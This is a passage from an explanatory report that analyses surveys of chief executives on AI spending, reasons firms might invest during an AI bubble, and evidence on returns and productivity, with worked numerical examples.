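The main difference is that the 2025 question referred to "budget" and the 2026 question to the capital budget. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, $4.5 billion in total costs and a $300 million capital budget, 10% of the whole budget is $450 million, or one and a half times the capital budget. It is hard to believe that four out of five chief executives meant that much. Some probably had a smaller budget in mind, such as the one for technology. If this company has a $200 million technology budget and spends $20 million of it on AI, its chief executive could have answered 10% in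 2025. The same $20 million is 6.7% of the capital budget, so the 2026 answer would be in the 5–10% band even if spending had not changed.

The bands differ too. The 2025 survey put a chief executive who answered exactly 10% in the 10–20% band, while the 2026 survey put the same answer in the 5–10% band. If all 37 people in the 5–10% band in 2026 had meant exactly 10%, the share at 10% or more would be 79%, almost the same as the 81% of the year before. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the boundary could matter. The 2025 question also looked twelve months ahead from August or September, while the 2026 question covered that year's budget.

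By contrast, average planned spending on AI in KPMG's quarterly surveys rose over roughly the same months, from $130 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 million in the first quarter of 2026.

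## Why a company might invest in AI during a bubble

Wilkins saw a contradiction in chief executives saying that there was an AI bubble and that they were spending heavily on AI. Even if the same executive gave both answers, they would contradict each other only if a bubble made AI a bad investment for every company.

In an investment bubble, companies invest too much in total, but some of them can still profit. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 million on AI. Six get back $12 million each, and four get back $2 million each. Together they have spent $100 million and recovered $80 million, so the group invested too much, but six of the ten made money. A chief executive who expects to be one of the six can consistently believe there is a bubble and still invest, although if all ten expect this, four of them will be wrong.

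A company might invest in AI during a bubble for at least five reasons, which differ in who gains. It may expect the AI to be worth its price now, or in ten years, or it may be paying a small amount to find out. It may also invest to keep up with a rival, even though both would be better off if neither invested. Finally, the investment may protect the chief executive while the company loses money on it.

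### Value to the buyer

A company that buys AI for its own use earns its return through lower costs or higher sales. Walsh described this kind of calculation, which does not involve AI share prices, to Lichtenberg (2026) in *CEOs are using one number in the AI age*. Walsh looks at the mix of labour and technology in each of KPMG's client projects, and expects labour's share of the cost to fall, technology's share to rise and the firm to handle much more work.

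Suppose a bank spends $20 million on a system that checks loan applications, and the system saves it $8 million a year for four years. The savings add up to $32 million, but money that arrives later is worth less today, because the bank could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If that return is 10% a year, the bank divides each year's saving by 1.1 once for every year it has to wait:

```
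value of savings = 8/1.1 + 8/1.1² + 8/1.1³ + 8/1.1⁴
                 = 7.3 + 6.6 + 6.0 + 5.5
                 = 25.4
net value        = 25.4 − 20 = 5.4
```

The project is worth about $5.4 million after subtracting its cost. If AI share prices halved the next day and nothing else changed, the project would still be worth the same amount. A company that invests for this reason should respond to news about its own savings and ignore the stock market.

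In practice, a crash would change other things too. The table shows how some of them would affect the bank's project.

| What happens | Net value of the project ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5.4 |
| The supplier fails after two years and the system stops working | −6.1 |
| The supplier fails after two years, and replacing it costs $3 million and half a year's savings | −0.1 |
| A recession cuts the savings to $6 million a year from the second year | 0.8 |
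| The bank's discount rate rises to 15% before it commits | 2.8 |
| Computing gets cheaper and adds $1 million a year to the savings from the third year | 6.8 |
| Computing gets dearer and takes $2 million a year off the savings from the third year | 2.5 |

Supplier failure does the most damage. In October 2026, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Is First AI Bubble Domino to Fall* (Koebler, 2026) reported the collapse of a company known for chatbots that play fictional characters. Its users were mostly consumers, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when a bank's supplier fails. The bank's loss depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. As an example of a cheaper model, Hodjat, the Cognizant executive, pointed Fortune to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model comparable to ChatGPT for a fraction of the cost. If the bank can replace the model but keep the software around it, the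 second supplier row in the table is closer to the truth than the first.

A recession would hurt the project because fewer people would apply for loans. The project breaks even if it saves $6.3 million a year, so savings could fall about a fifth short of expectations before the bank would have done better not to invest. Whether an AI crash would cause a recession is disputed. In *AI isn't in a bubble*, Edwards (2025) reported that some analysts thought even a correction was unlikely to trigger a US recession, partly because technology companies were funding their investment from cash flow rather than debt. Edwards was writing in October 2025, before the companies announced much larger investment plans for 2026, and the argument weakens as they borrow more.

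Higher borrowing costs matter mainly before the bank commits to the project. Until then, the project remains worthwhile at any discount rate below about 22%, though a company that is short of cash may still cancel it because it can't fund every worthwhile project. Once the bank has spent the $20 million, a higher interest rate can't undo the purchase, but it does make any variable-rate loan that funded it more expensive.

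Computing prices could rise or fall as a result. Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, writes in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that prices are lower and competition is higher than three years ago, while profits "remain elusive". That is bad for AI builders but good for the companies that buy from them. But if builders have been selling below cost, a crash could end the discounts, and the survivors could raise their prices.

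A company can also do better by waiting if computing might become cheaper. Suppose $5 million of the bank's $20 million would buy computing equipment whose price would halve in a crash. If the bank waits a year and there is no crash, it gets the same project a year late, which is worth $4.9 million today. If there is a crash, the project costs only $17.5 million and is worth $7.1 million today. Waiting is then better than investing now if the chance of a crash within the year is above about 21%, assuming that the crash does no other harm. A bubble can therefore be a reason to delay buying, but only if the chief executive expects it to burst soon. KPMG published nothing about when its respondents expected a crash.

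Share prices can also influence buyers because managers draw information from them. According to *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2019), which uses data on US firms from 1996 to 2011, managers often use the valuations of similar companies to judge their own growth prospects. If AI optimism has pushed up competitors' shares, the bank's managers may conclude that the $8 million annual saving is realistic when the true figure is $5 million. The project would then lose $4.2 million.

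### Staged investment

A company that doubts the value of AI can spend a little to find out. Suppose a retailer is considering a system that forecasts demand. A pilot in a few shops costs $2 million, and extending the system to all its shops costs another $8 million. The retailer sees a 40% chance that the full system will be worth $16 million and a 60% chance that it will be worth only $2 million. If the pilot reveals which, the two ways of investing compare as follows, in millions of dollars:

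```
commit to everything at once:  0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 2 − 10 = −2.4
decide after the pilot:        0.4 × (16 − 8) − 2      =  1.2
```

The retailer loses $2.4 million on average if it commits at once. With the pilot, it gains $1.2 million on average, because 60% of the time it avoids spending $8 million on something worth $2 million.

The pilot breaks even at a 25% chance of success, so a chief executive who expects most AI projects to fail could still approve it. A company that thinks this way would prefer small first steps and short contracts, and it would cancel many projects. Some of the quarter of chief executives who told KPMG they had "adapted their approach" may have meant this.

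KPMG's figures on capital budgets are harder to explain if a company is only experimenting. A $2 million pilot is less than 1% of a $300 million capital budget, so the retailer would need to run seven or eight a year to reach the 5% threshold. But a company can pilot some projects while others are in full use. In a separate survey of business leaders covering the last quarter of 2025, KPMG (2026) found that 26% of organisations had deployed AI agents, up from 11% in the first quarter. Most were therefore still at an earlier stage with agents, whether out of caution or because deployment was difficult.

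The pilot also has to be informative. If its result is right only 80% of the time, the retailer sometimes extends a bad system and sometimes abandons a good one, and the average result falls from a gain of $1.2 million to a loss of about $0.2 million. Pilots can easily mislead, because a system may do well in three shops with enthusiastic managers and badly in the other three hundred.

Companies may also find it hard to stop investing. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects going because abandoning one would make them look less able. These "living dead" projects accumulate across the industry. In the model, when a public shock forces a few companies to abandon projects for reasons unrelated to their managers' ability, many others quit at the same time because doing so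 alongside others hurts their managers' reputations less.

Each failed system that the retailer extends anyway costs it $6 million, and if it does this after more than one in three failed pilots, it would have been better off without the pilot. *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), the Boston Consulting Group survey that Wilkins cited, found that only 6% of companies planned to pull back if AI did not pay off. Some of the rest may have had good reasons to expect later returns, but a company that almost never stops gets little benefit from investing in stages.

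### Rivalry

A chief executive may also invest because a competitor will. Suppose two insurers each make a profit of 10, and an AI system costs 3. If only one insurer buys it, quicker service attracts customers from the other and shifts 6 of profit to the buyer, which then makes 13 while the other makes 4. If both buy it, no customers move and each makes 7.

| | Second insurer does not invest | Second insurer invests |
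|---|---|---|
| First insurer does not invest | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| First insurer invests | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Whatever the second insurer does, the first makes 3 more by investing. It makes 13 instead of 10 if the second holds back, and 7 instead of 4 if the second also invests. The second insurer is in the same position, so both invest and make 7 each, although each would have made 10 if neither had invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

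The two insurers spend a total of 6 and earn nothing extra, which is a small investment bubble. Both chief executives can know this in advance and still be right to invest, so there is no contradiction in expecting a bubble and investing anyway. An agreement to hold back would solve the problem, but it would probably break US antitrust law.

"It's stressful if you're not investing, if you're not keeping up," Walsh told Lichtenberg in the interview, because a company that falls behind has "the risk of losing market share". This risk also helps explain Walsh's claim that AI spending is required. In the game, an insurer that cuts its AI budget saves 3 and loses 6.

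Other surveys suggest that the motive is common. IBM (2025) found that 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind drove investment in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question covered technology in general, and IBM sells AI. In KPMG's quarterly survey for the end of 2025, 76% of business leaders agreed that "AI natives", companies built around AI from the start, were beginning to take market share. KPMG gives a figure of 14% for the previous quarter. Market shares don't change that quickly, so the rise probably reflects a change in the question or in respondents' mood.

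The result of the game depends on AI drawing customers from one insurer to the other. If AI shifted only 2 of profit this way, an insurer that invested alone would make 9 and its rival 8. Each insurer would then do better by not investing, whatever the other did. Companies should therefore feel the most pressure from rivals to invest where customers can easily compare and switch, as with car insurance, and much less in a business such as a regional water supply.

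The game also has only one round, whereas a real insurer that holds back can buy the system a year later, perhaps for less and with fewer faults. If few customers leave in the meantime, the late buyer may end up better off. Rivalry justifies investing during a bubble only when an early lead is hard to reverse.

### Reputation

The headline on Wilkins's article gave a less respectable reason, that chief executives keep spending on AI "because all their friends are". *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments. This wastes money, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about what future employers will think.

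In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has private information about whether the investment will pay. This information is useful if the manager is able and worthless if not, but nobody knows which managers are able. Employers then judge the managers by what they chose and how it turned out. The important assumption is that able managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

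Some invented numbers show why a shared mistake costs less. Suppose half of all managers are able, and AI is as likely to pay as not. Able managers all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, while each of the others in effect tosses a coin. The first manager has seen good evidence and invests. If the job market assumes that the second manager also acts on the evidence, it will give the following chances that this manager is able:

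| | AI pays | AI does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager also invests | 65% | 46% |
| Second manager holds back | 13% | 53% |

The second manager has a 46% chance of being thought able if both managers are wrong, but only 13% if the first manager is right. Two able managers would have seen the same evidence, so if they disagree, at least one of them isn't able, and the one who turns out to be wrong gets the blame.

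Now suppose the second manager has seen bad evidence. Combined with the first manager's good evidence, this puts the chance that AI pays at 50%. Investing then gives the manager an average reputation of about 56%, compared with 33% for holding back, so the manager ignores the bad evidence and invests. Once employers understand this, they learn nothing from the second manager's decision, and neither does anyone else watching to see whether AI is worth buying.

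*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that Scharfstein and Stein's result usually doesn't depend on able managers making the same mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. The two managers' evidence can be independent, as long as the investment initially looks slightly more likely than not to pay off. Suppose everyone begins with a 60% belief that AI will pay off. After one piece of good evidence and one of bad, the second manager is back at 60%, and the best way to look able is to make the choice that will probably turn out right, which is to invest. Investing gives an average reputation of 48%, compared with 42% for holding back.

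This can lose the manager's company money. If success earns it $10 million and failure costs it $20 million, a 60% chance of success means an average loss of $2 million. The manager invests anyway, because reputation depends on being right, not on how much money is at stake. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that such copying is certain to start if enough managers decide one after another.

Chief executives feel pressure from the people who judge them. In a BCG survey published in May 2026, 61% of 351 chief executives said their boards were rushing AI, and in BCG's January survey, half of chief executives tied their job security to getting AI right. Neither result shows that chief executives are copying other companies. A board may push for AI because it has good reason to expect a return, and a chief executive who fears being fired over a failed project has reason to be careful.

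Managers may also copy each other because they learn from each other. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who combine their own information with what they infer from other people's investments. This can produce a boom and then a bust around an unproductive technology. Investors in the model invest because they mistakenly think the technology is good, not to protect their reputations.

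This difference matters for the quarter of chief executives who saw a bubble. A manager who has learned from other companies' spending that AI is valuable should not think those companies are overspending. A manager who privately thinks they are, but invests to keep up appearances, fits the reputation theory much better. But people with that motive are unlikely to admit it, even in an anonymous survey.

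### Time horizon

A company may also expect a bubble to affect the next year or two but be planning for the next ten. In KPMG's CEO pulse survey, 77% of respondents believed that generative AI "may have been overhyped" over the past year but that its impact over the next 5–10 years was likely to be underhyped. A company with this view can expect disappointing results and falling share prices in the short run and still want to invest.

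The statement combines two claims, and respondents had to accept or reject them together. A chief executive who thought the past year's hype was about right but expected great things in the long run could agree only with the second. We don't know how many of the 77% who agreed were in that position. In the question-and-answer part of its press release, KPMG dropped the first claim and said only that 77% believe generative AI's long-term impact is underhyped.

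Hype and a bubble are also different things. If AI matters more than people expect, its builders' later profits may justify today's prices, in which case there is no bubble. But a technology can have a huge impact without making much money for the companies that built it, because competition may pass the benefits on to their customers. The 77% and the 25% from the bubble question could also be almost entirely different people, since as few as two chief executives could have given both answers.

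Slow returns are plausible. Walsh told Axios that "it takes time to revise process" and that companies would have to change long-standing ways of working. Suppose a manufacturer spends $20 million on AI, saves nothing for three years while it reorganises, and then saves $8 million a year for five years. At a 10% discount rate, the project has a net present value of $2.8 million, although it looks like a failure at the end of the third year. If the savings arrive two years late, the project loses $1.2 million in present value.

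Long-run optimism alone doesn't explain why the manufacturer should invest now. If it could wait three years, spend the same $20 million and start saving straight away, the project would be worth $7.8 million today. Starting early makes sense only if waiting wouldn't remove the delay before savings begin, for example because staff have to learn the system by using it. Training the workforce, the chief executives' most common use for AI money, fits that explanation, but buying computers that will be obsolete before the savings arrive does not.

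### Riding the bubble

Some investors put money into a bubble because it is a bubble, hoping to sell before it bursts. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) explain why this can be rational and can keep a bubble going. They note that bubbles have often formed around real advances such as railways, electricity and the internet.

In their model, enthusiastic traders push an asset's price up faster than its true value rises. Better-informed investors notice this one after another, but none knows whether they are early or late. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold. An investor who sells immediately misses further gains, and one who sells too late loses them all, so each waits for a while after noticing the bubble. Because they don't all sell at the same time, the bubble can continue long after they all know about it.

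Suppose a share is rising 3% a month faster than a safe investment and would lose 40% in a crash. An investor who cares only about the average result should hold it for another month as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below about 7%.

The danger is in mistiming the bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued during the internet bubble but held on to them. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger Fund, another hedge fund, refused to buy such shares and had to close because its returns fell behind those of funds that did.

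This theory describes people who own something they can sell at the inflated price, such as shareholders. AI builders can also benefit from a bubble by selling new shares. Suppose a builder has 9 million shares that are worth $20 each but trade at $50. It sells another million at $50 and spends the $50 million on a data centre that turns out to be worth only $35 million. The company is now worth $215 million, or $21.50 a share. The original shareholders have gained $1.50 a share from a bad investment, at the expense of the people who bought the new shares. They would have gained even more if the company had kept the cash, but investors might not have paid $50 a share if it hadn't been building data centres.

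An AI buyer is in a different position. The bank's loan system consists mostly of software that fits its own records and staff who know how to use it. Nobody would pay much for either, before or after a crash, so the bank can only recover its $20 million by using the system. A buyer could benefit from the bubble if announcing AI projects raised its share price, and its executives could then sell some of their shares. But that gain would come from the announcement, and announcing a small project might raise the price just as much.

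### Telling the reasons apart

KPMG published no question about motives, and the investment figures don't reveal them either.

KPMG could have distinguished between most of these reasons by asking chief executives what their company would do if its rivals stopped buying AI, and whether it would welcome a rule that made every company stop, including itself.

| Reason for investing | If rivals stopped buying AI | If every company had to stop |
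|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | Carry on | Worse off, because it loses the savings |
| Staged investment | Carry on with pilots that work | Worse off, because it can't find out |
| Rivalry | Carry on and take their customers | Better off |
| Reputation | Probably stop too | Company better off if the project was a poor one |
| Time horizon | Carry on | Worse off in the long run |

In the survey, 77% of the chief executives agreed with a statement that places AI's larger effects years ahead, as the time-horizon explanation requires. This is the closest that KPMG's published results come to identifying a reason for investing, but it doesn't show that the executives were investing because they believed this.

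Other answers can be interpreted in more than one way. The top factor for prosperity over the next three years, named by 60%, was "the pace of AI innovation and risk management". A chief executive who fears faster rivals could choose that, and so could one worried about cyberattacks. 57% had adapted their existing measures of return on investment to better capture the value of AI. A careful buyer would do this to find benefits left out of the old measures, such as faster decisions, while a chief executive with a reputation to protect might do it to make a weak project look respectable.

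In its January survey, BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI. Among those in the United States, 52% were confident that it would pay off and 23% felt "pressured to act or risk falling behind". Confidence was more common, at least among the feelings they were willing to report. But a confident chief executive could expect savings this year or in ten years, and one who feels pressure could fear losing customers or looking foolish in front of the board.

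## What returns companies report from AI

Most chief executives in the CEO pulse survey said their companies' investments in generative AI had so far met or exceeded expectations. When KPMG asked about the "returns and value" from these investments, 16% said they were below expectations, 64% said they met them and 20% said they were above. The difference between the 20% and the 16% could easily be due to chance. The three answers add up to 100%, so KPMG apparently had no option for companies that could not yet tell.

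### Why "at expectations" does not mean profitable

The answer shows how a company's returns compare with its forecast, and the company may have forecast a loss. Suppose a retailer spends $10 million on a system that answers customers' questions. It expects to save $1 million in the first year, while staff learn to use the system, and $6 million in each of the next three. If it has saved $1 million after a year, its returns match expectations, but it still has $9 million to recover. A rival that spent the same amount, expected to get back $25 million and got $15 million would be below expectations with a profit of $5 million.

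Reported returns also depend on how a company measures them, and 57% of the chief executives had adapted their measures over the previous twelve months. Suppose the retailer's old measure counts only money saved, so a system that cost $10 million and saved $8 million has a return of −20%. If a new measure also counts 60,000 hours of saved staff time at $50 an hour, or $3 million, the return becomes +10%, although the company has no more money than before. The new measure may well be better if staff used those hours to serve more customers, but the change from −20% to +10% doesn't show that returns improved.

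If all 100 chief executives answered both questions, at least 41 of the 84 whose returns met or beat expectations were also among the 57 who had adapted their measures (84 + 57 − 100). KPMG did not report whether the new measures gave better results than the old ones, or whether companies had also lowered their expectations.

Walsh told Axios that most companies were "not actually realizing nor can they see the return on investment." That can be true even if 84% of chief executives had got what they expected, because a company in the first year of a four-year project has no return yet and may have expected none. "Nor can they see" could also mean that companies can't measure their returns, and a chief executive who can't measure them might pick the middle answer for lack of evidence either way.

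Walsh was also describing companies in general, while the respondents had a reason to be generous because they were judging spending they had approved.

### How long chief executives expected to wait

The retailer's patience would be typical if most companies expected their returns to take years. KPMG asked about this in its annual CEO Outlook, and the answers of American chief executives changed sharply between 2024 and 2025:

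| Expected wait for a return | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months to 1 year | 1% | 21% |
| 1 to 3 years | 21% | 69% |
| 3 to 5 years | 68% | 9% |

KPMG concluded that chief executives were "accelerating their expectations", but some of the change may come from the passage of time. The end of 2027 was more than three years away in the summer of 2024 and less than two and a half years away a year later. A chief executive who still expected a return at the end of 2027 would therefore have moved from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. This explanation assumes that chief executives had the same investments in mind both times. If they were thinking of new projects, they did expect faster returns.

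The question also changed subject, from generative AI in 2024 (KPMG, 2024) to AI in 2025. A manufacturer that already uses AI to spot faulty parts could expect a quick return from expanding that use, even if it expected chatbots to take years to produce one.

Under either explanation, most returns were not yet due when KPMG ran the CEO pulse survey in early 2026. About five months earlier, in the 2025 Outlook, 78% of chief executives expected to wait at least a year for returns. For many companies, "at expectations" could therefore mean that they had no return yet and had not expected one.

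### PwC's and Teneo's results

Surveys of reported financial results are more informative than KPMG's question about expectations. PwC, another Big Four accounting firm, surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025. It weighted the worldwide results by the size of each country's economy, according to PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026).

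PwC asked chief executives how AI had affected their companies' revenue and costs over the previous twelve months. In the full results, which PwC (2026) published in January, 30% reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs, including 12% who reported both. These figures imply that 44% reported at least one of these gains and 56% reported neither.

Some of the 44% may still have lost money on AI. PwC published no figure for profit, and 22% of chief executives said AI had raised their costs. A publisher whose AI added $3 million in sales and $5 million in costs would count among the 30% with higher revenue.

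If PwC's result held for KPMG's 100 respondents, at least 40 (84 + 56 − 100) would have met or beaten their expectations without higher revenue or lower costs. The samples differ, and large American companies may do better than the worldwide average. Still, PwC's result fits Walsh's remark to Axios much better than it fits reading KPMG's 64% as a sign of profit.

PwC argues that isolated projects rarely pay and that companies have to use AI widely. Among the companies with both higher revenue and lower costs, 44% had applied AI extensively to their products, services and customer experiences, compared with 17% of the others. PwC adjusted the comparison for industry, size and location, but the financial gains could have come before the wider use, because a company that makes money from its first AI projects has good reason to start more. PwC also advises companies on AI, so it benefits if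 they accept its explanation.

Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, asked about projects rather than whole companies. It surveyed more than 350 chief executives of listed companies from mid-October to mid-November 2025, according to Tech.co's *CEOs Remain ‘All-In’ On AI, Despite Patchy Returns*. In *Scaling AI for Success*, Teneo asked what percentage of AI projects had "delivered a tangible ROI". The answer was 44% for internal uses, 40% for administrative ones and 39% for customer-facing ones.

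Gizmodo's *CEOs Want to Keep Pouring Money Into AI, Despite Weak Returns* (2025) restated this as most executives seeing no returns from their AI projects. That does not follow, because if 40% of the projects at every company produced returns, every chief executive would see returns from some projects.

A 40% success rate can be profitable. If a company runs ten projects at $2 million each, and four of them bring in $6 million each while the rest bring in nothing, it spends $20 million and receives $24 million. If the four successes brought in only $3 million each, it would lose $8 million. Teneo's percentages fit both cases because they don't include the size of the gains.

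Teneo also asked how soon new AI projects should show a positive return. Among chief executives of large companies (those with revenue of $10 billion or more, according to Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), 84% expected to wait more than six months. Only 47% of the roughly 400 institutional investors surveyed expected to wait that long, so shareholders can consider a project late while the company still considers it on schedule.

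### Effects on productivity

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and other economists working with central banks surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected productivity, defined as sales per employee, at each executive's firm over the past three years. Overall, 89% of executives reported no effect, as did 91% of those in the United States.

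The average gain was 0.29% over the three years. To calculate it, Yotzov and colleagues counted an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. Only 11% of firms reported any effect, so the average among those firms was about 2.6%.

This is stronger evidence than the consulting firms' surveys provide. The American respondents are unpaid members of a panel run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, whose staff verify their identities, and the panel broadly matches the mix of American firms by size, region and industry. Most of the firms are therefore much smaller than those in the CEO pulse survey. Larger firms use AI more, so 91% may be too high for KPMG's respondents.

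Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured productivity in two ways. They surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. First they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the gain that those two answers imply:

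```
implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI
```

If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%. On average, the executives' direct answers were well above the gains implied by their other two answers:

| Average gain in productivity from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
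| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The median implied gain in 2025 was zero, so a minority of firms accounted for the average. Baslandze and colleagues noticed that the gain reported for 2025 equals the implied gain expected for 2026, and suggested that better work takes about a year to turn into revenue. But the same executives who reported the 1.8% gain also made the 2026 forecast, so the match may show only that they expected the gains they perceived to appear in revenue.

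A company can become more productive with AI and still lose money on it. The company in the earlier examples has $5 billion in revenue and a $300 million capital budget. A 0.6% productivity gain with the same staff would bring in $30 million of extra revenue. If materials, delivery and other costs take 80% of that, $6 million is left to pay for the AI. If the company spent $15 million on AI that year, which would put it at KPMG's 5% threshold, it would lose $9 million.

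Most firms in the survey spend far less than that. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and the median among firms with at least 500 employees was $300,000. Such small sums are unlikely to have transformed these businesses. Firms that had invested in 2025 had higher average implied gains, from 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the sector.

US Census Bureau data also show that most businesses use AI sparingly, if at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those the bureau contacted. Only 18% of firms used AI, and 57% of those had it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. The paper's abstract reports that firms using AI more broadly also performed better commercially, but as with PwC's correlation, this may be because successful firms can afford to do more with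 AI.

### Why returns might come late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Fortune (2026) applied the line to AI. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because productivity first dips and then rises above where it started.

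Accounting can cause part of the dip. Suppose an insurer has 50 of its 1,000 claims handlers spend a year designing a new process around AI. It handles 5% fewer claims with the same payroll, so its productivity falls. Its accounts record the 50 salaries as a cost but don't record the new process as an asset, even though it may be useful for a decade.

AI can also cause real disruption. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that factories that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use, roughly the gap between an average factory and a fairly heavy user, was associated with 1.33% less output from the same inputs.

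A second method, which focuses on factories whose use of AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills, gave a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues don't consider this figure typical of well-prepared companies. They also found that factories using AI held more inventory and bought more robots, which suggests that production itself was changing. At older factories, about half of the loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

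Among the companies that survived, early adopters later grew faster on average, especially the younger ones. The data predate the spread of generative AI, however. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot doesn't have to rearrange a production line, so its dip might be much shallower.

Preparing data is another early cost. In 2024 and 2025, American chief executives told KPMG that data readiness was one of the main obstacles to using AI. Suppose a bank keeps its customer records in three systems that spell names differently, and cleaning them up costs $6 million. Each AI project that uses the records then costs $2 million and brings in $5 million. After one project, the bank has spent $8 million and received $5 million, so AI looks like a failure. After three, it has spent $12 million and received $15 million.

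Some benefits are also hard to measure in money. Baslandze and colleagues report that firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions by about 3% in 2026. Company accounts don't record better decisions. Similarly, if an accountant finishes a report two hours early, the company still pays the same salary. It gains money only if the accountant does other useful work or the company eventually needs fewer accountants. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, British executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which saves money slowly.

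### The case that the returns are missing

A sceptic can answer that a promise of later returns fits any result, since a lack of gains this year can always be explained as a delay. Businesses had three years to find uses for ChatGPT and similar systems, but by early 2026 nine in ten firms saw no effect on productivity. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 60% of firms expected no effect over the next three years. The average forecast of a 1.4% gain, or 2.3% in the United States, therefore depends on a minority of firms that expect large gains.

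*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares early adopters' reasons for using AI in 2019 with later outcomes in their industries. The two did not consistently match, according to TechInformed. Businesses have become better at predicting whether they will use AI, but predicting whether it will bring a return is much harder.

American output per hour has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, but Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that AI is not the reason. Output grew about as fast as before, while hours worked grew much more slowly. Luck thinks companies kept too many workers through 2020 and 2021 and have since been correcting this.

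Luck tried six measures of exposure to AI, and none predicted which industries' productivity grew faster. If AI were responsible, the most exposed industries should have improved most. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept, however, predicted where growth in hours worked slowed. Luck also rejects the comparison with the early years of the personal computer, because hours worked were rising then.

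Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But AI adoption explained little of the national increase, which is consistent with Luck's main point. Luck's industry data end in 2024 and, as the CSIS article acknowledges, can't rule out gains at individual firms. The data do make it unlikely that AI had transformed whole industries by then.

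AI could also work well without making money for the companies that buy it. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. Suppose AI saves two competing insurers $8 million a year each, and competition then forces each to cut its premiums by the same amount. Their customers gain $16 million a year, while the insurers keep none of the savings and still have to pay for the AI. The economy would benefit, but waiting longer would not help the insurers.

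### Evidence that would settle the question

Late returns, missing returns and returns that go to customers would look different in data from the next few years:

| Measurement | Returns are late | Returns are missing | Customers get the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied gain when finance executives look back on 2026 | Near the 1.8% they forecast | Near 2025's 0.6%, or lower | Low, because price cuts hold down revenue |
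| Profits of companies that adopted AI in 2023, compared with similar companies that adopted it in 2025 | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| Output per hour in industries that use AI heavily | Speeds up a few years after adoption | Grows as in other industries | Speeds up |
| Prices in those industries | Change little at first | Move as in other industries | Rise more slowly than elsewhere |

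The comparison of profits would have to include companies that gave up on AI or went out of business, or early adopters would look better than they were. It would also need companies that had performed similarly before they adopted AI. In a cleaner test, a large company would introduce the same system in randomly chosen branches and compare their profits with those of the other branches over several years.

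Some of this evidence should arrive soon, because Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year from 2026. Their existing results and those of Baslandze and colleagues are already dated. Both teams had finished collecting answers by the end of January 2026, and companies have had access to better AI systems since then.

If KPMG repeated its question in 2028 and 64% of chief executives still said their returns were in line with expectations, the result would not show whether the returns had arrived on time or the chief executives had stopped expecting them. KPMG could distinguish between the two by asking how much each company had spent on AI, how much it had got back, and whether it had calculated both figures the same way as the year before.

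## What other surveys of executives and investors found

In other surveys, from 10% to 51% of executives saw an AI bubble or signs of one. KPMG's figure, a quarter, is well within that range, but the range is wide largely because the sponsors asked different questions. The results on spending were more consistent. Most executives planned to spend more on AI, and nearly all chief executives would accept a year without a return, but only about half of executives would keep investing if a bubble burst.

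### Chief executives on the bubble

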